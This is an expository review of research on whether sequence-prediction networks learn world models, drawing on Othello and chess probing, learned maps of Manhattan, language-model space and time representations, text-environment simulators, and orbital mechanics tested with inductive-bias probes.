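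Associations in data do not always determine the effects of an intervention. For example, records from two houses might show that a switch and a lamp are always both on or both off, each half the time. In the first house the switch controls the lamp, while in the second a hidden timer controls both. The records are identical however long they run, so a perfect predictor of them would be the same for both houses. But if somebody turns the switch on by hand, the lamp is certain to be on in the first house and has only an even chance of being on in the second.

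Text also records what happened when people flipped the switch, and the internet is full of clinical trials, repair manuals and complaints about things that broke. To predict a trial report well, a model has to predict the result of an intervention. I think this refutes the claim that text can never teach causes.

The argument does not show that a model can answer causal questions about experiments nobody has run or described, and a pure predictor never runs experiments itself.

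### Fixed depth and shortcuts

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it predicts a token. Following a taxi through a thousand turns one at a time would take a thousand steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can instead combine neighbouring turns in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 turns. They proved that such shortcuts exist for every finite automaton and that many automata need even fewer layers.

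Such a shortcut can give exactly the right state, so it isn't necessarily a failure to model the world. But it does count against the premise that training finds the real mechanism, because the taxi moved one step at a time, not in pairs of pairs. The difference shows up in unfamiliar cases. The transformers Liu and colleagues trained were accurate on sequences like those in training but less accurate on longer ones and ones with a different mix of symbols.

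A model can overcome much of the limit on its depth by writing out its reasoning, because it runs again for every token and a longer solution therefore allows more steps in sequence. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite good when "allowed to think out loud". William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that year that transformers with enough written steps can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but prediction training may not find them, especially since people seldom write out every step.

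### Many mechanisms for the same text

Even a perfect predictor would not have to contain the mechanism that produced its data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate exactly the same sequences. All of these processes require a predictor to distinguish the same pasts, because those pasts lead to different futures. Prediction can therefore reveal which differences between pasts matter, but not which of the processes produced the data.

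Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks encoded beliefs about each agent in a separate part of their activity, and probes could read both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though this did not work for every process they tried. In this case, the division in the networks matched how the data was produced. But the paper also proves that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other, so finding two agent-like parts in a network would not show that two agents had produced the data.

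In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary process in which people picked the images they liked, and others from ordinary gradient training. Changing one parameter in an evolved network could open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained networks distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. A test of outputs alone could not have told the networks apart. However, these were tiny networks that each drew a single image, and training on varied data might push a large network towards better organisation.

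In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that separately trained networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, rather than settling on different mechanisms that fit equally well, because larger networks trained on more tasks have fewer solutions open to them. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked how often both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that should count as strong agreement.

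In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this with randomly shuffled pairings, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. This is evidence that text and images push networks towards some of the same categories, which is much less than a shared model of how the world works. For example, two networks can both place a picture of a wine glass near a picture of a tumbler but make different predictions about what happens when somebody drops one.

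## Board positions, places and dates found inside trained networks

Theory doesn't determine which mechanism a predictor will learn, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. They began with board games because a simple program can compute the true board position after every move and compare it with the network's internal state.

### Probing Othello-GPT

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square now.

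In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

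They then trained probes to find out whether the network represented the state of the board. After each move, they saved the 512 numbers that a given layer produced and used an ordinary program to work out the true board. They trained the probe to predict from the 512 numbers whether a square was empty, black or white, using 80% of the examples, and measured its errors on the rest. Training the probes did not change Othello-GPT.

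A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A small two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong at Othello-GPT's best layer. The same kind of two-layer probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of the model, so training had made the board much easier to read.

### Editing the board

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore tested whether Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affects its moves by changing that representation and checking whether the moves changed to match.

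If the disc on E6 was white, for example, the researchers adjusted the network's activity after the latest move until the probe classified E6 as black. They did this at a middle layer and every later layer, because the later layers otherwise partly restored the original disc from information the edit had not changed. They left the list of moves the network received unchanged.

Li and colleagues compared the N moves that were legal on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT could not have learned what to do on those boards by memorising examples of them.

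### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%. Black and White take turns, so the activity that represents the mover's discs stands for black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black cannot easily account for this switch.

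This discovery made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues altered a disc by adding a fixed row of numbers, the "mine" direction for its square, to the network's activity, and the network then made only 0.10 errors on average. Erasing a disc in the same way led to 0.02. The discovery also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a fact is absent, since the network may represent it in terms the researchers haven't thought of.

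From about the middle of the game, however, Othello-GPT often had the right set of legal moves before the layer where its board was complete. Nanda and colleagues suggested that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, the network also uses simpler shortcuts. It still responded correctly to edits, with about 0.11 errors, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that even a transformer with a single layer played legal moves about 95% of the time, so simple methods can usually produce a legal move.

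### Chess and the skill of the players

These edits worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games, so the finding might have depended on training with random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set, with about 130,000 games, was too small. He trained transformers to predict the plain text of 16 million human chess games one character at a time. Linear probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network.

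Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from its internal board. Without the deletion, about 41% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, and the illegal moves were usually moves of the missing piece. With the deletion, 92% were legal. In at least one case, the deletion also made the positions of other pawns on the internal board less distinct.

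The network had also learned to estimate how strong the players were, which helps predict their moves. Karvonen found the direction in its activity that separated strong players from weak ones, and added it while the network played against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. This raised its win rate only from 70% to 72% in games from normal starting positions, but from 17% to 43% in games that began with 20 random moves. A pure predictor can evidently be better at a task than its ordinary output suggests. In this case, the random moves may have looked like the work of bad players, leading the network to predict more bad moves.

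Balogh and Jelasity doubt that the board positions found inside chess networks have much effect on the next move. While testing 24 such networks, they had a program choose legal moves that would confuse the board probe as much as possible, to see whether the networks would then play illegal moves. In the network trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 16 million human games, only 19% of the illegal moves that followed would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too.

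This is good evidence that an accurate probe does not guarantee sound play, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use its internal board. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network may already have finished using it, while Karvonen's probes worked best somewhat earlier. The errors could also arise when the network computes a move from the board.

### Maps and dates in language models

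A network trained on a board game learns from that game alone. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar representations of the wider world in Llama-2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used the base versions, which had been trained only on prediction. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activity at the last token of its name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and trained other probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

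For the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world, 86% within the United States and 36% within New York, where most of the places were obscure. They accounted for 84% of the variation in historical figures' dates of death. Probes were nearly always more accurate on larger models, and more powerful probes were only slightly more accurate.

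Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe itself might have supplied the map. If a model represented only which country a place was in, the probe could learn where each country is and put every place in the middle of its country. To test this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training. With no countries withheld, the predicted positions of about 7% of all places were closer to a given place's true location than its own predicted position was. For places in withheld countries, this rose to 16%, still well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The probe tended to put a withheld country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. The researchers called this weak evidence that the models represent location itself, and noted that a hierarchy of regional labels could still explain it.

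The researchers also tested, on a small scale, whether a model uses this information. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model tracked when works of art came out. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book had appeared. They did not show that the models reason with the maps, for example to work out which of two cities a traveller would reach first. A map of places and dates is also static, whereas Othello-GPT's board changes with every move.

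A language model can learn such a map partly because people tend to mention neighbouring towns together. *Reality and Practice* discusses the claim that different networks converge on one model of reality. It accepts that they converge but argues that, according to the claim's own mathematics, they share a statistic about which things occur together in the data. In geography, this statistic is hard to distinguish from a model of reality, because which places writers mention together depends heavily on where the places are. The two differ for facts that writers rarely mention together, or mention together for some other reason.

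### Larger models since 2025

More recent studies have extended these results to larger models, mostly testing one ability at a time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained language models including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello. Using a method meant to avoid the weaknesses of probes, it reports more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. The 2026 belief-state experiments described earlier are another example.

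*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) brings together many such findings and argues that they make it increasingly hard to claim that language models are insensitive to underlying structure. It also concludes that no single type of mechanism explains what the models do, so they may use heuristics alongside world models.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model relied partly on a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 comes to about 92. Another part of the network computed the last digit, 5. Combining the two gave the correct answer, 95, though schools teach a different method.

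### Othello-GPT's bag of heuristics

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied how Othello-GPT works out its board. They found a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The network applies this rule only in that part of the board. The rule is wrong when the disc on B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

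The network seems to get from the board to legal moves in a similar way. A move to a given square is legal if the board contains any one of 15 to 18 patterns, such as a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. Across all squares, there are 1,036 patterns. Within three layers, the researchers found neurons that detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by about 1.5 percentage points on average, so each neuron contributes only a little. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only a collection of independent heuristics, but they called the report interim and could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact method.

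A commenter on their post partly defends the network, arguing that many local rules that are usually right may be close to the best its design allows. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous position. A transformer can't do this, because it completes the previous board only in its later layers, and the early layers working on the present position can't access those. It has to work out the present board almost from scratch in a few steps.

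### When a set of rules amounts to a world model

The heuristics and the editing experiments are compatible. The rules that jylin04 and colleagues found describe how the network constructs its board and how it gets from the board to a move. The edits show that both stages use the same representation of the board. If each rule led straight from past moves to the next move, we would have no reason to expect a change to one disc to produce the legal moves for the whole altered position, especially when that position can't occur in a game. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in both the representation sense and the causal sense, though it also uses shortcuts late in the game.

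A long list of rules can also be exact. The 1,036 patterns cover every way a move can be legal, so a network that represented the board correctly and detected all the patterns would never make an illegal move. But each rule that constructs the board is right only most of the time, and the network depends on other rules to correct the errors.

Each rule in the list applies to only one place. A person who knows how discs flip along one row knows how they flip along every row, but a network with a separate rule for each place has to learn each one from examples, so it should fail where examples are missing. The copy of Othello-GPT trained without one of the four openings does not settle whether the network has a general rule, because almost any local pattern that follows that opening also comes up after the others. A better test would leave out of training every game in which discs flip along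 one edge, then check whether the network predicts correctly there. A network with a general rule should need far fewer examples of that edge than one that has to learn a new set of local rules.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of reuse is widespread. They call a representation *fractured* if a network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, and *entangled* if things that should be independent affect one another. They compare this to badly organised software, where programmers have copied the same code into many files with slight changes.

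Their main evidence is the two networks that draw the same skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity also forms a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the network uses mostly the same parts to draw both sides of the skull. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only in the output. The order of learning may explain the difference, because the evolved skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls.

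Kumar and colleagues also tested combinations of neurons, in case the trained network looked more orderly that way than one neuron at a time. In another test, they changed the parameters in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull lost its shape.

Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers reply that GPT-4 may have unified its arithmetic, or may only cover more cases while remaining fractured inside. That is possible, but it means they treat wrong answers as evidence of fracture without treating right answers as evidence against it. Only studying the internals of large models can settle whether these models are fractured.

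In the main follow-up so far, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) accept that gradient training tends to fracture representations, but argue that changing the loss can prevent much of this. The team, which includes two of the original paper's four authors, trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. When networks trained this way drew a butterfly, their internal patterns were visibly more regular.

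They also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. With a standard method that discourages large parameters, one network got at least 99% of its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve examples it had not seen. Adding the penalty cut that number by a factor of about 12. The standard run also ended with regular internal patterns, which partly answers the original claim. Gradient training can therefore take a network from memorised cases to a general method, at least when it continues long after the network has fitted its data.

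It is much less certain whether this happens in language models. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most damage where training data is sparse, as it is at the edge of human knowledge. Experiments on a subject with fewer than ten thousand possible questions cannot test this prediction.

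## Tests of coherence on street maps, chess and text environments

Other experiments test for a world model in the behaviour sense by checking whether a network's outputs fit one consistent world. The best-known experiment uses taxi rides through Manhattan.

### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues started with the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The records did not include the turns each taxi took, so the researchers generated routes in three ways, each for a separate training set. The first set used the shortest path for each ride. The second used "noisy" shortest paths, calculated after randomly altering the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third used random walks, which wander around the city before they reach the destination.

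They trained transformers from scratch on each set, using only next-token prediction, and kept the best one for each. The shortest-path network had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion. All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's intersection from their activity in 91% to 99% of cases. For pairs of places not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

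The networks did much worse on the compression measure, which tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Their scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Probe accuracy | Compression | Valid routes with no detours | 1% detours | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.12 billion | 91% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
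| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 92% | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places, and a program traced each route on the real map. Whenever a route took a turn that didn't exist, the program added a street that would let the route continue for as long as possible. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets.

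A network with a perfect map that sometimes output the wrong turn would also produce false streets. To test this explanation, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors. But the random pairs of places were unlike those in training, and about 20% of the random-walk network's routes between them were invalid, compared with 1% on the usual test.

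### Detours in Manhattan and Othello

In the detour test, a program sometimes replaces the network's chosen turn with another legal turn from which the destination can still be reached, and the network has to find its way from there. When the program replaced 1% of turns at random, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Rides in that network's training set average about 40 tokens, and at this rate roughly a third of rides that long would include at least one detour. A single unexpected turn was therefore usually enough to make the network fail.

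The random-walk network handled detours far better. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the program replaced half of its turns, and 74% of the time when the program replaced three quarters of them. When the program instead replaced three quarters of the turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, about half the routes were still valid.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between the two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The championship version had a compression score of 0.00 and the random version 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves at random, the championship version completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the random version.

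### Whether prediction or narrow data is at fault

Differences in the training data explain these results. Taxis in the shortest-path data never take a wrong turn, so the data doesn't include how a ride continues after one, and the network's predictions there don't affect its training loss. Random walks and random games contain all kinds of unusual situations, and a network trained on them has to predict accurately in those situations to get a low loss.

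The random-walk network also had more data, but the amount doesn't seem to be the main reason for its advantage. The noisy shortest-path network had 14 times as many training tokens and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network, yet it did no better on compression or detours. The effects of variety and amount are harder to separate in Othello, because the random version also trained on far more games.

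The championship version's compression score may also make it look worse than it is. Two openings can lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength. A network that estimates skill, as Karvonen's chess network did, should therefore predict different moves after each opening. But estimating skill can't explain why the championship version made illegal moves after detours.

Narrow training data does not fully explain the failure either. Nearly three million shortest routes must cover most of Manhattan's streets, and a person who pieced together a map from them could find a new route after a wrong turn. But the network could reach a very low loss without building such a map. This is evidence against Sutskever's premise that training finds the mechanism behind the data, but not against the weaker claim that a predictor learns an accurate model when it cannot predict its data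 well without one.

The training objective seems to matter too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that learning to predict several future tokens instead of one gave the network better compression and greater robustness to 1% detours on the same shortest-path rides.

### A good map that the network misreads

Vafa and colleagues concluded from their networks' outputs that none had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many rides at the moment the taxi was there. They then used these averages to locate the taxi on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, they identified the location correctly at least 90% of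 the time.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. In rides where the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the network's pattern for the taxi's intersection with its pattern for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The network chose the right turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases. With the patterns of random intersections, it did so in 8%. The network had also learned how the streets connect. Probes of its activity could predict which intersection a legal turn led to in 89% of cases, at intersections the researchers had left out of the probes' training.

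The false streets seem to come mostly from the network losing track of the taxi's position on this map. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. On familiar rides, the pattern for the true intersection is clearly the strongest. It weakens on rides that are already long but still far from their destination, and the pattern for another intersection can then become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual one.

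Situations in which a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up only 0.1% of those in training, but 5.4% of those in a test like the one used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the network's pattern for the true intersection, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but correcting the network's location in this way did not eliminate the failures.

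They also found that the compression score can be misleading. They took pairs of 12-move routes that ended at the same intersection and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 with the nearest destinations and 0.17 with the farthest. In nearly every case, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activity at the end of both routes. The low scores came from mistakes later in the long continuations, so they don't show that the network failed to recognise that the routes had met.

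None of this shows that the networks trained on shortest paths have coherent maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably locate the taxi at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one. A trained probe located the taxi about 92% of the time in the shortest-path network, but using the probe's patterns to move the taxi worked only about a fifth of the time. Beckmann and colleagues considered the training data the most important of the factors they compared.

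Longer training may also help. For *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Jayden Teoh and colleagues trained an 88-million-parameter network for six passes over the random walks, compared with one pass for the 1.5-billion-parameter network. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the hardest detour test, the small network succeeded 78% of the time and the large one 63%. The small network also had a different shape, with many narrow layers, so longer training may not fully explain its higher score.

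### Chess networks under attack

Random detours can miss a network's weaknesses, so Balogh and Jelasity built a chess opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves. The opponent plays White against the network. On each turn, it tries every legal move and plays the one after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the network's top choice is illegal or if the network wrongly declares the game over.

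They attacked 24 networks of about 86 million parameters, trained on six sets of games with four training methods. Each network played 1,000 games that began with ten moves from its training data. In ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves at least 99.7% of the time. But the attack succeeded in 97% of games against the network trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games, and in about 39% against the one trained the same way on 16 million human games. For the random-game network, about half of these failures were false game endings and most of the rest were illegal moves. None of the 24 networks was sound, and repeating the test with the Llama design led to the same conclusion.

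The advantage of training on human games seems to contradict the Othello result. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on human games assigns high probability to good moves, which are also legal, and that its replies keep the game in familiar positions. A random player might choose evenly among thirty legal moves, so even an ideal predictor would give each a probability of only 1/30, and a small error can make an illegal move the top choice.

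To test how much the human-game network depended on familiar positions, the researchers started its games with random legal moves. The attack succeeded in 67% of games after 20 such moves and in 86% after 60. So the network had learned to play legally in the kinds of positions people reach, but it was much less reliable elsewhere.

Networks trained on larger sets of games were consistently harder to attack. Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks to predict all the legal moves instead of the one move a player made. For the network trained on ten million random games, this increased the average length of a game under the strongest attack from about 51 moves to 81, though the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. Many networks trained this way suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training, so what they had learned about the rules apparently depended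 on the length of the game.

A network trained to output the board position as well as predict moves was about as easy to attack as one trained only to predict moves, even when it was trained on enough games to output the position almost perfectly.

These experiments are also a reason for caution about the Othello network that passed the detour test. Balogh and Jelasity tried the least-likely-move detours from the Manhattan experiment on the chess network trained on ten million random games. The detours succeeded in 52% of games, compared with 97% for the stronger attack. A network can therefore handle many detours and still have gaps that a stronger attack would expose.

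### Seating puzzles for language models

Language models learn from much more varied data than taxi rides or chess games. Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats, using statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". When the statements determined the whole arrangement, the models found it 77% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4 always did.

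The compression test used two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible. After each list, the researchers asked the model whether each of five further statements could still be true. The model failed if any of its answers differed between the two lists. Scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama-2 to 0.53 for the larger Qwen 1.5 model, and GPT-4 scored 0.21.

The scoring is strict, so these figures may understate the models' coherence. If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time and made its errors independently, it would pass only about 21% of the tests. GPT-4's score could therefore come from fairly frequent careless mistakes. Still, three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, and a model that checked all six should have made very few mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer models, and the old scores are weak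 evidence about the systems of 2026.

### Predicting the results of actions

The taxi and chess networks predict the next move, but a planner also needs to predict what a move will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this second kind of prediction in five text environments, programs that reply in words to typed actions. ALFWorld simulates household chores, SciWorld simulates simple science experiments, and TextWorld is a text adventure. WebShop simulates an online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the replies of software tools.

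For the first four environments, the researchers recorded GPT-4o's actions and the environments' replies. They then trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the next reply from the history and the latest action. They started from the base versions and used no reinforcement learning in this step, so the models still learned only to predict recorded data.

Qwen's prediction matched the true reply exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, 98.6% in SciWorld, 70.6% in TextWorld, 79.1% in WebShop and 48.9% in StableToolBench. Llama's results were nearly the same. Exact matching is a hard test because a correct reply in different words counts as wrong, which affects TextWorld in particular. The high scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld were easier to reach because the researchers gave the models a full description of the starting state, including facts hidden from an agent,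 such as what is inside a closed drawer.

General-purpose models did worse without this extra training. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77% of replies exactly in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld. Some of the gap probably comes from unfamiliarity with the environments' exact wording.

A small error in one predicted reply could make all the later ones wrong, so Li and colleagues also tested whole tasks. They had other language models carry out tasks as agents in the predicted world, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. When Qwen predicted the environment's replies, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The ratio compares overall success rates, so it can miss differences between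 the predicted and real worlds on individual tasks.

WebShop was harder because a model can't predict which products a search will return if it has never seen the shop's stock. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o as the agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. So the model mainly lacked facts, and once it had them it predicted the effects of the agent's actions quite well. Even imperfect predictions helped the agent. GPT-4o bought the right product 29% of the time on its own, and 35% of the time when it could simulate a purchase up to ten times before paying.

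Accuracy improved with more data and larger models, but how much depended on the environment. In the three rule-based worlds, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters already did well. WebShop needed about 70,000 runs, and accuracy in StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000. The model also handled new room layouts and types in ALFWorld. Agents' success rates there stayed close to those in the real environment, so the model had not simply memorised the rooms.

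But the version of the paper published in 2026 stresses that the benefits depend on how much of the possible behaviour the training runs cover. GPT-4o's runs contain few of the odd actions that weaker agents take, and the predicted world was often less reliable for those agents. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared training on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with training on 1,000 runs from each of four different agents. The mixed data made the model more reliable for the four agents missing from it, whose average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and slightly less reliable for the agents included in it, whose average fell from 0.81 to 0.79. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent missing from the mixed data, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but this agent rarely succeeded, so a few tasks make a large difference to its ratio.

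## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravitation

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves round the sun in an ellipse, with the sun at one focus. His rules let astronomers predict a planet's position very accurately, but they were no help with the path of a cannonball or the pull of the moon on the tides. Later in the century, Isaac Newton found a law that covers all of these. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

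F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion.

Both theories predict the orbit of a single planet equally well, so a network's accuracy at predicting orbits doesn't show which of them it has learned, if either. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore looked at what a trained network does when it has to learn something new. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks." This experiment tests for a world model in the inductive bias sense, whereas the taxi and chess experiments tested the outputs of a finished network.

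### The inductive bias probe

The probe finds out which rules a network favours by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small set of new examples. For a board game, it works like this:

1. The researchers choose the world model they want to test for, a function φ that gives the state φ(x) for every list of moves x.
2. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1. This creates an artificial task in which the answer depends only on the state.
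3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples and record its guesses for other lists of moves.
4. They repeat this with 100 different tasks and study all the guesses together.

No single guess about an unseen state is right or wrong, because the labels are random. But a network that learns in terms of states should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should often differ. Let m_D(x) be the network's guess for x after fine-tuning on the data set D. The two measures are

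R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

with the probabilities taken over tasks and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how well the network *respects* state, and D-IB how well it *distinguishes* states. As with compression and distinction, a network has to do well on both. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

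The state of a solar system consists of continuous quantities, so two states are almost never identical. For orbits, the researchers instead compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly. They measured how far apart each learner's predictions for two inputs were, averaged over many tasks. If the network learned in terms of the true state, the two distances would match.

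### Ten million simulated solar systems

Each simulated system had a star and up to ten planets. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. They recorded 1,000 positions per system, one week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the other half, and turned the coordinates into tokens. The 10 million systems produced 20 billion tokens.

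They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it was.

The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on tasks whose answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

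They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's theory defines. Given 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions.

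The researchers ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, none of which makes physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from a learner with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. Such a search always returns some formula, however erratic the numbers, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network's forces follow no law than that the network learned five laws.

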